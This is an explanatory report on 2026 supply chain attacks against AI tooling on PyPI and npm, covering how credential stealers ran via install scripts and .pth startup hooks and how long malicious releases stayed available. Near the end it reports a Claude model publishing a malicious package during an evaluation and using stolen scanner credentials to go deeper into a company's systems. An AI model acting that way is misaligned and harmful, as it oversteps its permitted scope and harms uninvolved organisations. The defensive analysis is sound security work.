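# Short-Lived Supply Chain Attacks on AI Tooling and Whether Detection Can Keep Pace

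## How packages reach machines and how a release turns malicious

A software supply chain attack reaches its victims through software they install on purpose. An attacker who cannot easily break into a company's network may be able to put harmful code into a component the company already uses, which the company's own machines will then download. Attackers often use open-source packages because most programs combine a modest amount of original code with dozens or hundreds of packages that other people write and maintain.

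In 2026 attackers repeatedly compromised AI tooling, the software people use to build or run AI applications: model libraries, gateways that pass requests to models, agent frameworks, and coding agents with their plugins. They hit the gateway LiteLLM in March and October, the Python library of the model developer Mistral AI in May, and Microsoft's Agent Framework in November. Each time they published a new version of a genuine package under its own name, with code inside that steals passwords, keys and access tokens. Such versions usually disappear within minutes or hours, but an automated build system can install one seconds after it appears, and a stolen key keeps working after the malicious version is gone.

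### From an install command to running code

A registry is a public service from which anyone can download packages. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. The people who maintain a package upload each new version under the project's name, and users fetch it with a package manager, a program such as pip or uv for Python. No reviewer approves an upload before it goes live, and the volume would make that hard: Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counted more than 900 new projects on PyPI every day, before any new versions of old ones. (Larson works on security at the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI.)

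Installing a package also installs the packages it needs. Anyone who installs Microsoft's `agent-framework`, for instance, also gets `agent-framework-core`. `agent-framework` is a direct dependency of an application that uses it, and `agent-framework-core` is a transitive one, pulled in by another dependency. Developers often don't know the names of their transitive dependencies. Larson put the transitive reach of `num2words`, a small package that spells out numbers, at more than 300,000 a day.

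A developer who lists a dependency can specify one exact version or a range. The requirement `litellm>=1.80` accepts version 1.80 and every later version, including those not yet released.

When a build machine runs `pip install litellm` without specifying a version, pip requests the list of files under that name from PyPI, discards those that don't fit the machine's operating system and Python version, and selects the highest stable version left. It reads that version's list of dependencies and makes the same selection for each of them, and for theirs, until it has a set of versions that satisfies all the ranges. Then it downloads the files and unpacks them into `site-packages`, the folder where Python looks for installed code. No one reviews anything during this process. Going by the times in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged* (2026),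 a machine that ran this command at noon UTC on 21 October 2026 received LiteLLM 1.107.0, which contained a credential stealer and had been uploaded 21 minutes earlier.

On a laptop that already had an older LiteLLM, the same command would have changed nothing, because pip leaves an installed version alone unless the user adds an upgrade option. But CI/CD pipelines, the automated systems that test, build and release software, commonly start each job on a blank machine, so every run installs everything again.

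Pinning fixes a package to one exact version, so a developer who writes `litellm==1.106.2` gets that version today and next month. A lock file pins every dependency, including transitive ones, and records a hash for each file, which is a fingerprint computed from the contents that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. PyPI's *Incident Report* on the March attack warns that the output of `pip freeze` is no substitute for a lock file, since it lists versions without hashes.

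According to the same report, PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and took the newest version. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, and the malicious March versions were downloaded at a little under half that rate while they were available. The estimate compares a two-and-a-half-hour window with a weekly average, so it could be off by a fair amount, but even half that share would be a lot of machines.

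A lock file doesn't protect against a malicious release that is the newest version when someone refreshes the file, because the refresh records the malicious hash. It also doesn't cover the tools that build workflows often fetch from elsewhere, whose version labels may not refer to fixed versions. In March, attackers changed 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, a component that runs the security scanner Trivy inside GitHub workflows, to point to malicious code, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Workflows that used one of those tags looked pinned but ran the attackers' code the next time they started.

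### Three moments at which package code can run

Files on a disk do nothing until some process runs them, and what triggers that process decides which machines a malicious release harms.

An npm package can declare scripts that npm runs during installation, before or after it unpacks the files. In October 2026 attackers put such a script into the npm development kit of Tensorlake, a cloud platform that runs AI agents in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the script ran even if developers never imported the kit or started anything on the platform. The platform's isolation did not protect them, because developers install the kit directly on their own workstations and build machines. Python is a little stricter. Its prebuilt package format, the wheel, has no installation script, but a package that pip must build from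 source runs its own build code.

Other code runs at import, when a program loads the package. The malicious Mistral release, `mistralai` 2.4.6, worked this way. In May, LiteLLM told its users that the release did not put them at risk, because its gateway reaches Mistral's models directly over the web and never imports that library.

The third moment is when Python itself starts. Each time, it reads the files ending in `.pth` in the `site-packages` folder. These files mainly add folders to the list that Python searches for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with the word "import". *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) notes that an author can chain as many further statements onto that line as will fit. According to the Python documentation's *site* page, these lines run at every start, whether or not the program will use the package they came with. A `.pth` file that carries code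 in this way is a startup hook.

The attackers who hit LiteLLM in March used two of these triggers on one day. Datadog Security Labs found the same payload in both malicious versions, in the gateway's own code in 1.82.7 and in a startup hook in 1.82.8. Version 1.82.7 ran the payload only for people who used the gateway module. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing 1.82.8 was enough. The hook runs the next time Python starts after installation, but on a build machine that is usually seconds later, and pip is itself a Python program. This delay matters most when someone catches an affected machine early. After the November attack on Microsoft's package, the security company StepSecurity advised users to isolate affected machines before running Python or pip again, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer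 slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026).

Later attackers used a startup hook from the outset, both in the October LiteLLM release and in the two malicious versions of `agent-framework`. The `agent-framework` versions also kept their dependency on Microsoft's genuine `agent-framework-core`, so the framework behaved normally while the stealer ran.

Python's maintainers are slowly restricting this path. Under Warsaw's accepted proposal, Python will keep executing the import lines in `.pth` files for three more years and then ignore them. Packages that need to run something at startup will name a specific function in a separate `.start` file, which is easier for people and scanners to inspect, but a malicious package can still name a malicious function there. When Python's Steering Council accepted the change in the *PEP 829* discussion thread, it acknowledged that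 the proposal closes off one technique and leaves the broader threat about the same.

### How attackers come to publish under a real name

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a name close to a popular one. This tactic, called typosquatting, also affects AI tooling. OSV's *Malicious code in syncagents (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes a copy of the legitimate package `agentsync` under a shuffled name. The copy kept the original source code unchanged but added an undocumented Windows program file of almost 3 megabytes that loaded on import. Attackers also copy skills, the add-ons that give an AI agent instructions for particular tasks. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned skills and later added code that steals credentials.

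A lookalike package depends on someone mistaking it for the real one, so a developer can avoid it by checking the name carefully. That check was useless against LiteLLM 1.107.0, whose name and project page were genuine. The release also reached systems already set to accept the next version, without anyone deciding to install it that day. This kind of attack requires the right to publish the real package, which an attacker can obtain in several ways.

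One way is to steal a publishing token, a long string that a program uses instead of a password to upload a release. Projects often store the token in their CI/CD pipeline, and it stays valid until somebody revokes it, so a thief can use it weeks later. LiteLLM kept its tokens this way in March. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that all steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which included the publishing tokens, and that one step ran an unpinned copy of the scanner Trivy. They believe a compromised Trivy read the tokens. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* checked this explanation against the pipeline's logs and found the clean Trivy 0.69.3 in every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March. The sample may have missed a compromised run, so Trivy remains the leading suspect, but nobody has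 shown exactly how the token was stolen. Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token by giving an approved build workflow a short-lived credential for each upload.

An attacker can also take control of a project's release pipeline and publish through it, as happened to LiteLLM in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to one of the company's agent platforms. Staff quickly noticed and hid the file, but nobody revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation. With that access the attacker extracted two more engineers' tokens, pointed the release pipeline at a different repository, started a release under one identity and approved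 it under another. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week to get fixes out faster, although Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove it anyway. The company's own pipeline then built and signed the malicious version as it would any other.

The third way is to take over a maintainer's account, usually by phishing. Larson lists a July 2025 campaign that used the address pypj.org, one letter away from PyPI's own. PyPI has required a second login factor for publishing since the start of 2024, but a convincing fake login page can collect a typed code along with the password. PyPI therefore recommends factors that resist phishing, such as hardware keys.

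Outsiders often cannot tell which of these happened. None of the published analyses of the `agent-framework` attack explains how the attacker got in. They report only that the attacker still had access after PyPI blocked version 1.26.1, and used it to upload 1.26.2.

### Why attackers go after AI tooling

LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language models. A deployed gateway therefore holds the access keys for every model provider its owner uses, often together with database passwords and a cloud identity. An attacker can find in one process credentials that would otherwise have to be stolen separately. The October stealer tried to read provider keys from the gateway's database, though the researchers who analysed it caution that the code is evidence only of the attempt, not that it succeeded. Jensen and Wang found that the intruder's searches inside LiteLLM's own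 systems concentrated on tokens for using AI models, which fits the same aim. These tokens cost money, and a thief can use or resell them.

The machines that install AI tooling are also valuable to attackers. A developer's laptop has logins for source code, cloud accounts and package registries, and a CI/CD pipeline often has the right to deploy to production. The pace of the field may also help attackers, since people who want support for the newest models have a reason to install the newest release. LiteLLM went from version 1.82 in March to 1.107 in October, about one minor version every eight days.

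These groups may not have set out to attack AI in particular. The March campaign also compromised dozens of unrelated npm packages and a telephony library, and the May wave hit more than 170 npm packages besides Mistral's library. The attackers' next targets seem to have depended a good deal on which tokens they happened to steal.

Once it runs, a credential stealer quickly searches for many kinds of secrets. The 2026 examples looked for cloud and Kubernetes credentials, SSH keys, Git and registry logins, files of application secrets, command histories and the settings that running programs hold in memory. Some also looked for browser logins or cryptocurrency wallets. The October LiteLLM release also took the login files of coding agents such as Codex, Claude and Cursor. The malware then sends what it collects to a server the attacker controls, often in a single encrypted bundle.

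The `agent-framework` stealer copied what it found and also requested new access tokens from the cloud services the machine was entitled to use, so even a build system with no stored passwords was at risk. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that makes development environments, told Help Net Security that such a build system "is itself a credential".

Of everything the attackers steal, publishing tokens are what let them keep the attacks going. In March, after the Trivy compromise, they released a worm on npm that found which packages each stolen token could publish, copied the original descriptions so that nothing looked different, and uploaded a malicious new version of each package.

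## How long malicious releases stay available

The exposure window of a malicious release is the time from its upload until the registry stops serving it. For the LiteLLM versions of March 2026, PyPI reports a window of 2 hours 32 minutes, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports about 40 minutes. The two figures conflict, and the difference affects whether someone who ran a build at 12:30 that day could have installed a malicious version.

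### Where the clock starts and stops

PyPI divides the window in two. The reporting delay runs from the upload until somebody first tells the registry that something is wrong. The quarantine delay runs from that report until PyPI imposes a quarantine, a reversible block that stops people from installing a release, or a whole project, while staff review it. For LiteLLM the reporting delay was 1 hour 19 minutes and the quarantine delay 1 hour 12 minutes. (That adds up to a minute less than the published total, presumably because of rounding.)

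People and companies who inspect new releases can shorten the reporting delay, while the quarantine delay depends on PyPI's staff and its rules for acting on reports. In March, even if PyPI had blocked LiteLLM as soon as the first report came in, 60,000 to 70,000 copies would already have been downloaded, judging by the download logs discussed below.

Time to detection, meaning the time until a person or tool first identifies a release as malicious, can be far shorter than the reporting delay. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* states that the security company's automated tools flagged and blocked both versions within seconds of publication, and that the versions stayed on PyPI for at least two hours. Sonatype is describing its own product, but the two statements are compatible, because it could block the release for customers whose downloads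 pass through its tools while everyone else went on receiving it from PyPI. FutureSearch, an AI research company with an infected laptop, had a smaller gap between detection and reporting. Its *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) states that its engineer identified the malware at 11:40 UTC and emailed PyPI at 11:58, after confirming that the registry was serving it.

Removing a malicious release from the registry doesn't remove copies that users have already downloaded. Package managers keep downloaded files in a local cache, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) told users to empty the pip and uv caches because either tool could reinstall the release from its cache. The engineer found the malicious startup hook in two places in uv's cache and deleted both. The malware started again when he later reopened the code editor that had pulled in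 the package, but it isn't clear whether it came from a leftover copy or a fresh download.

Company mirrors, which store packages so that internal machines don't have to contact PyPI, can also keep a file after PyPI has removed it. Container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, are probably the longest-lived copies. An image built at 11:30 with an unpinned `pip install litellm` still contains the stealer if it is started in June. LiteLLM listed people who had built such images among those affected.

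### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

Accounts of the March attack agree on when it began. The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. FutureSearch's engineer read the 10:52 upload time, to the second, from PyPI while the release was still live. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) takes the 10:39 time from package metadata that the security company Endor Labs saved before the versions disappeared.

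Sources disagree about when the malicious LiteLLM releases were quarantined. Counting from 10:39, LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes would put the quarantine at about 11:19. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, a follow-up published the day after the disclosure, puts it at 11:25, or 46 minutes. PyPI's figure implies 13:11, or about two and a half hours, and Snyk gives roughly 13:38, or about three hours.

Most of this conflict can be resolved. At 11:58 FutureSearch's engineer downloaded version 1.82.8 from PyPI into an isolated container and found the startup hook inside, so the project cannot have been in quarantine at 11:19 or 11:25. This contradicts FutureSearch's own follow-up. The download time also fits PyPI's account to the minute, since 11:58 is 1 hour 19 minutes after 10:39.

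The download counts support the same conclusion. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) used PyPI's public download dataset to count 102,293 downloads of 1.82.8 and 16,846 of 1.82.7. The total of 119,139 matches PyPI's "over 119k". FutureSearch queried the same dataset only up to 11:25 and counted 46,996. If both counts are right, about 72,000 downloads came after 11:25, when PyPI blocked the project according to FutureSearch's follow-up.

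The remaining difference is the 27 minutes between PyPI's end time and Snyk's. PyPI's 13:11 is the better figure because PyPI imposed the quarantine and has the records, while Snyk marks its time as approximate. It isn't clear where LiteLLM's 40 minutes came from.

LiteLLM's advice to users was more cautious than its estimate, telling anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that they might be affected. The same page offers two user-contributed scripts that search an organisation's build logs for the malicious versions, but both check only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44. Unless a team changed those times, the scripts would miss a job that began at 13:00, even though it could have installed the stealer.

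PyPI blocked the whole project, not just the version that FutureSearch had reported. FutureSearch's public notice named only 1.82.8 at first and added 1.82.7 at 12:30. If PyPI had blocked only 1.82.8, new installs would have fallen back to 1.82.7, which was also malicious. The full block also prevented people from installing a clean LiteLLM from PyPI until 15:27, when, by Snyk's timeline, the bad versions were gone and PyPI lifted the block.

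### What 119,000 downloads imply

How many copies of a malicious release go out depends on three things, and to a first approximation they multiply:

malicious downloads ≈ normal downloads per minute × share of installs that take the newest version × minutes of exposure

PyPI estimated the share of LiteLLM downloads that went to the malicious versions from the package's normal download rate, the length of the attack and the number of malicious downloads. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or about 1,500 to 2,000 a minute, and PyPI used 1,700. At that rate, all versions together would have had about 258,000 downloads in the 152 minutes of the attack. The malicious versions had 119,000, or about 46 percent, which PyPI reported as a range of 40 to 50 percent.

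The share depends heavily on the normal download rate. It is 53 percent at 15 million downloads a week and 39 percent at 20 million. Snyk put LiteLLM's traffic at 3.4 million downloads a day, which would make the share 33 percent. The attack fell on a Tuesday, when build systems are probably busier than the weekly average, so the lower figures deserve some weight. A share between a third and a half seems reasonable.

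The share also wasn't constant. FutureSearch's count averages about 1,020 malicious downloads a minute up to 11:25. The rest of HiddenLayer's total averages about 680 a minute from then until 13:11. Some of the drop may be because people pinned older versions once warnings began to circulate around noon, and some may be due to the time of day.

A different measurement by FutureSearch gives a much higher number. Of the 2,337 PyPI packages it found that depend directly on LiteLLM, 2,054 (88 percent) allowed the malicious versions. Most of these (1,388) set a minimum version and no maximum, and another 283 set no limit at all. But this is a share of packages, not installs, so a package with three users counts as much as one with three million. It also doesn't account for companies whose lock files predate the attack, which get the old version whatever the packages' own requirements allow. Of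 the 32,464 downloads of 1.82.8 that FutureSearch counted, 23,142 came through pip and 8,901 through uv. Downloads of safe versions leaned towards uv, which FutureSearch attributed to lock files.

### telnyx, where the maintainers report the longer window

Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the same attackers uploaded two malicious versions of `telnyx`, the Python library of the telephony company Telnyx. According to PyPI, the versions were reported after 1 hour 45 minutes and quarantined 1 hour 57 minutes later, so they were available for 3 hours 42 minutes. No administrator had to act this time, because PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a pool of trusted reporters and automatically quarantines a project once it has enough of them. The delay between report and quarantine was still 45 minutes longer than LiteLLM's, perhaps because PyPI had to wait for enough reports.

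Telnyx (2026) gives a longer window in its own notice. It dates the first upload to 03:51:28 UTC and says both versions were in quarantine by 10:13. From these times, Wiz's advisory *GHSA-955r-262c-33jc* (2026) gives windows of 6 hours 22 minutes for version 4.87.1 and 6 hours 6 minutes for 4.87.2, which appeared at 04:07. PyPI's figure, counted from the first upload, would end the window at 07:33, which is 2 hours 40 minutes earlier.

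In this case, there is no test download at a known time to show when the quarantine began. Telnyx's wording, "by 10:13", allows for an earlier quarantine, and the advisory may have reported the latest possible time as the exact one. The public download log could settle this, since downloads of the two versions should stop when the quarantine began. Until someone checks, a team searching its own records is safer using 10:13 as the cutoff, and 3 hours 42 minutes is the better measure of how fast PyPI reacted.

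### agent-framework, blocked twice in 41 minutes

On 17 November 2026 the attacker uploaded version 1.26.1 of Microsoft's `agent-framework` at 20:35 UTC. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes, that the attacker uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later, and that PyPI removed that version after about eight minutes, or at about 21:16. Two other accounts are less precise but consistent with this. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* advises users to check for installs made up to roughly 21:20, and Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis for the security company Wiz, found both versions gone as of 21:30.

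PyPI thus served a malicious `agent-framework` for 39 minutes in total. Read puts the package's normal traffic at about 41,000 downloads a week, or four a minute, so about 160 people or machines would have downloaded it in that time if everyone took the newest version. If the unpinned share was the same as LiteLLM's, between a third and a half, the number falls to between 50 and 80. TechRadar's estimate of around 150 uses a higher rate of 287 an hour but seems to count only the first 31 minutes.

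All of these are guesses from averages. Several reports quoted the package's monthly total of almost 200,000 downloads, but IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* points out that this figure covers the whole project and doesn't show how often people installed the two malicious versions. The log that HiddenLayer used for LiteLLM separates downloads by version, so downloads of those two versions could be counted.

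This case does offer a rarer kind of figure, one from the attacker's side. The stealer sent what it found to an address at webhook.site, a public service that records incoming requests so developers can inspect them. Read confirmed that the attacker was using the free tier and that the address captured at most 50 requests. Free addresses accept 100 requests and reject the rest, so this one probably never reached the limit.

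The number of victims could be lower or higher than the 50 requests. A busy machine starts Python many times and could account for several requests, and researchers who ran the malware in a test environment may have added others. But a machine whose firewall blocked the connection would not appear at all, since the stealer didn't retry after a failure. Still, the estimate of 50 to 80 downloads and the ceiling of 50 requests are of the same order, which makes both somewhat more credible.

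The harm was small partly because the package was much less popular than LiteLLM. At the average download rate during the March attack, LiteLLM would have had more than 6,000 malicious downloads in eight minutes. FutureSearch's laptop downloaded its copy six minutes and 18 seconds after the upload, so an eight-minute window would not have prevented that download.

### Why downloads are not victims

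FutureSearch's follow-up overstated the evidence by treating the 23,142 pip downloads of LiteLLM 1.82.8 as 23,142 environments in which the malware had run. The download log records only that PyPI sent a file, which does not necessarily mean that the malware ran or stole anything.

Some downloads never lead to an installation. The FutureSearch engineer who fetched 1.82.8 into a container deliberately did not run it, but his download is still in the log. Security companies download new releases to examine them, and mirrors copy them automatically.

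Some installations never run the malicious code. LiteLLM 1.82.7 harmed only people who loaded the gateway module, so an unknown share of its 16,846 downloads did no harm. For telnyx, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3* (2026) notes that a typo in 4.87.1 kept its malicious code from running automatically. Anyone who received only that version probably escaped harm, though the advisory still recommends assuming full compromise. Datadog Security Labs similarly advises teams to separate machines that only have the package from those that probably ran it, but not to call a machine safe unless they can prove that the code never ran.

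A build system can inflate a malicious package's download count. If a team's pipeline runs 30 times in an afternoon, it may download the package 30 times, and the attacker gets much the same credentials each time.

Other errors make the count too low. PyPI's log doesn't record installs from a cache or a company mirror, or servers started from a container image that already contains the malicious version. A single download can reach hundreds of machines through these routes. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect of these errors for LiteLLM, and I am wary of any precise figure for its victims.

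A count of the systems that ran the code is more informative, and one exists for an unusual case. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had published a malicious package to PyPI during a cybersecurity evaluation. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic Incident* that 15 real systems ran the package within an hour, including a security company's malware scanner.

### The cases of 2026 side by side

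Other AI tooling suffered similar attacks in the spring, but the notices mostly list the affected versions, which makes it harder to learn how long each attack lasted. AgentGuard's *PyTorch Lightning malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 (April 30, 2026)* (2026) covers a library for training models and tells users to look for installs between 30 April and 1 May, which limits the window to two days but does not give its exact length. In May, PyPI quarantined the entire `mistralai` project and the entire `guardrails-ai` project, a framework for checking model outputs, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026). Vulners' *PT-2026-41973* (2026) reports that the `guardrails-ai` quarantine came within about two hours of publication.

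StepSecurity reported that the attacker uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's `durabletask`, a library for long-running workflows, within 35 minutes. That is the time between the first and last uploads, so it doesn't measure how long the versions stayed available.

| Package | Date in 2026 | Malicious versions | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 24 March | 1.82.7, 1.82.8 | 2 h 32 min | PyPI |
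| telnyx (not AI tooling, same attackers) | 27 March | 4.87.1, 4.87.2 | 3 h 42 min, or up to 6 h 22 min | PyPI; Telnyx |
| PyTorch Lightning | 30 April | 2.6.2, 2.6.3 | Two days at most | AgentGuard |
| mistralai (same wave as TanStack on npm) | May | 2.4.6 | Ended by quarantine of the whole project | SafeDep |
| guardrails-ai | May | 0.10.1 | About 2 h at most | Vulners |
| durabletask (not AI tooling) | May | 1.4.1, 1.4.2, 1.4.3 | Uploads spread over 35 min | StepSecurity |
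| LiteLLM | 21 October | 1.107.0 | Contained the same day | LiteLLM |
| agent-framework | 17 November | 1.26.1 | 31 min | TechRadar |
| agent-framework | 17 November | 1.26.2 | About 8 min | TechRadar |

The table has too few measured windows to show that the drop from two and a half hours in March to eight minutes in November is a trend. PyPI and several security companies were also already watching the package in the eight-minute case.

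### Windows that are still open

Older figures are much higher. In 2020, Marc Ohm and colleagues surveyed 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems and found that a package had been available for 209 days on average before anyone reported it publicly. Most of those packages were lookalikes with few users, whereas a hijacked version of LiteLLM reaches a thousand machines in its first minute or so, and each gives someone a chance to notice the attack. The drop from months to hours therefore reflects a different kind of attack at least as much as better detection.

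Data on these windows also have a selection effect, because nobody can measure a window until someone catches the attack and closes it. Suppose attackers upload ten malicious releases in January, PyPI removes nine within three hours, and the tenth goes unnoticed for 300 days. Someone who tabulates the cases in February finds nine attacks with an average window of under three hours. A year later, the same person finds ten attacks with an average of 30 days. Most of the windows are still under three hours, but the February table left out the release that gave its attacker the most time to steal.

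Luck seems to have played a part in the discovery of the March attack. The startup hook in LiteLLM 1.82.8 launched a new Python process, which triggered the hook again, and the cycle repeated until FutureSearch's laptop was running 11,000 processes and froze. FutureSearch calls this a bug in the malware and says it made the attack visible. Version 1.82.7, which had no such hook, had been up for 1 hour 51 minutes when FutureSearch added it to the notice, and by then people were already investigating.

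Read found that the `agent-framework` stealer avoided the earlier mistake by setting a marker that kept it from running again in the processes it started. PyPI still blocked it within 31 minutes, which is decent evidence that catching a malicious release no longer depends on mistakes in the malware. But the stealer ran every time Python started on any machine that had installed it. A release that did nothing for its first month, or acted only inside one company's network, would give users and scanners much less to notice.

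## What attackers can do before removal

The length of an exposure window isn't enough to work out whether a particular machine came to harm. A machine escapes only if someone's verdict that the release is malicious takes effect there before the machine installs it. If both times run from the moment of upload, the condition is:

time to enforcement < time of install

Time to enforcement is the time until a verdict blocks the release at the place where a given machine gets its packages. Time to first install is the time until the release is first installed on any machine, and an organisation can also calculate it for just its own machines.

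Suppose an attacker uploads a malicious version of a package to PyPI at 10:00. A build server installs it at 10:02, PyPI quarantines it at 10:30, and a developer runs the same install command on a laptop at 12:00. The quarantine protects the laptop, but by 10:30 the build server has had the attacker's code on it for 28 minutes, and the quarantine doesn't remove that code or undo anything it did.

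Both machines would have fared the same if PyPI had needed only five minutes, or an hour and 50 minutes. Faster enforcement helps only the machines that would have installed the release between the new blocking time and the old one, and there are none in this example.

Time to enforcement can differ from one machine to the next. If the laptop gets its packages from a company mirror that copied the release at 10:02, when the build server requested it, PyPI's quarantine does not protect the laptop. A package firewall, a proxy that checks packages before download, may block the release for its customers long before PyPI acts.

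### How soon the first installs come

The best measurement of an early install comes from the attack on axios, a JavaScript library for web requests with over 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026 an attacker who had taken over the lead maintainer's npm account published axios 1.14.1. This version pulled in a dependency whose install script fetched a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker run commands on the machine. Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' computers, saw a Mac run the trojan 89 seconds after the release. Datadog Security Labs (2026) found the same publication time, 00:21:58 UTC, in npm's records.

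Huntress counted at least 135 of its customers' machines contacting the attacker's server before npm removed the malicious versions of axios, about three hours after the release. It saw the first install 89 seconds after the release, but because it monitors only its customers' machines, the actual first install may have been earlier. Sophos, which also monitors customers' machines, first detected the attack at about 00:45, some 23 minutes after the release, and found it widespread by 01:00. The two companies' first detections probably differ mainly because they monitor different machines.

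A rough calculation suggests that the real figure was much lower than 89 seconds. If installs arrive at random, the average wait for the first one is:

average wait ≈ 1 ÷ (normal downloads per minute × share of installs that take the newest version)

axios gets about 10,000 downloads a minute, so even if only one install in a hundred took the newest version, the average wait would be under a second. Microsoft's `agent-framework` gets about four downloads a minute. With a third to a half of them unpinned, the wait would be 30 to 45 seconds. Mirrors and scanners account for some of the earliest downloads, so the first victim probably comes a little later than this. But nobody could plausibly review a release of a popular package before the first machine installs it, unless the review happens before the registry starts serving it.

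The axios timeline also includes a detection that came in time but didn't help most users. The attacker uploaded the malicious code in a dependency, `plain-crypto-js` 4.2.1, at 23:59:12. The security company Socket's automated tools flagged it at 00:05:41, about 16 minutes before the attacker released the axios version that needed it. npm removed the dependency at about 03:29. Measured from the axios release, the time to detection is negative and the time to enforcement is more than three hours.

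### Which systems install first

Unpinned builds are the obvious candidates because they start on blank machines and run at all hours. npm projects often specify dependencies with a caret, as in `^1.14.0`, which accepts any later version below 2.0.0. The axios attacker published 1.14.1 for these projects and, 39 minutes later, 0.30.4 for those still on the old 0.x line. Huntress thinks such ranges on build systems and developers' machines explain the 89 seconds, although it doesn't report what started the install on each of its 135 machines.

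A lock file keeps a project's own builds from installing a new malicious release before it is removed. FutureSearch points out that this doesn't help people who install the project as a library, because they get the newest LiteLLM version that the library's published requirements allow.

Update bots can bring a new release even to teams that pin every dependency. Dependabot and Renovate, for example, check the registries on a schedule and propose updates to a project's pinned versions. Many projects automatically run their tests on every proposed change, and the tests install the new version, so the release may run in the team's own pipeline before anyone has approved it. How much an attacker gains depends on the secrets available to that test run.

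Plugins for AI tools can install packages in ways that users easily overlook. Many AI applications call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. Programs called MCP servers provide these tools. An application often starts a local MCP server with `uvx` for Python or `npx` for JavaScript. These commands run a package immediately, first downloading it and its dependencies if they don't already have a usable copy.

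The malicious LiteLLM reached a FutureSearch laptop in March when the code editor Cursor tried to load an MCP server that the company had mostly stopped using, according to FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*. The server listed LiteLLM as a dependency without a version, so `uvx` fetched the newest one. The engineer's own project was safe because it used LiteLLM 1.70.4 and excluded versions 1.77.3 and later. But `uvx` built a separate environment for the server, where that limit didn't apply. Cursor's log records 77 packages installed, though the engineer hadn't typed a command.

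Coding agents also install packages as part of larger tasks. SentinelOne (2026), which sells software that detects malicious behaviour on computers, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code updated LiteLLM to a malicious version on a customer's Mac. The agent was running with its permission prompts turned off, so no human approved the update. SentinelOne's software killed a Python process that had already begun to decode the malware, and the company says the whole response took under 44 seconds. The install wasn't blocked, but by SentinelOne's account the malware was stopped before it stole anything.

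The frequency of such installs is less certain. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom Security's finding that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on some developers' machines. The article also reports two or three direct installs a day on developers' machines, which comes to fewer than 100 a month, so the 350 may be a count of something else. Even at two installs a day each, agents on 1,000 developers' machines would install a package every 43 seconds on average. Few of those installs will involve the package under attack, but one is enough for the attack to reach a machine.

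Malware scanners can be compromised early in an attack. In July, the security company's scanner installed and ran the Anthropic model's package to examine it, and Sharma reports that the scanner's environment held real credentials. The package stole them, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

### Mastra, where the attacker prepared a day ahead

Mastra is an open-source framework for building AI agents in JavaScript and TypeScript. On 17 June 2026, an attacker used the hijacked npm account of `ehindero`, a maintainer with publishing rights across the project, to release new versions of more than 140 Mastra packages. Microsoft (2026) considers the attack consistent with earlier activity by a group it calls Sapphire Sleet, which it also blames for the axios attack. Sophos links the axios attack to a group that raises money for the North Korean regime.

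The Hacker News' *144 Mastra npm Packages Compromised via Hijacked Contributor Account* (2026) explains that each new Mastra version added one dependency, `easy-day-js`, a copy of the well-known date library `dayjs`. The Mastra versions contained no malicious code themselves. The attacker uploaded a harmless version of `easy-day-js` on 16 June, then released version 1.11.22 on 17 June with an install script that fetched malware. Socket's *140+ Mastra npm Packages Compromised in Coordinated Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the Mastra packages specified `^1.11.21`, a range that includes 1.11.22, so npm selected the malicious version automatically.

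Publishing `easy-day-js` a day early made it look more ordinary. By the time Mastra's packages depended on it, it had a version history, and anyone who looked up 1.11.21 would have found a working date library. The axios attacker similarly published a clean `plain-crypto-js` 18 hours ahead, which Huntress thinks made scanners less likely to flag the next version just because the account was new. Someone comparing the new `@mastra/core` with the old one would have seen only an added date library.

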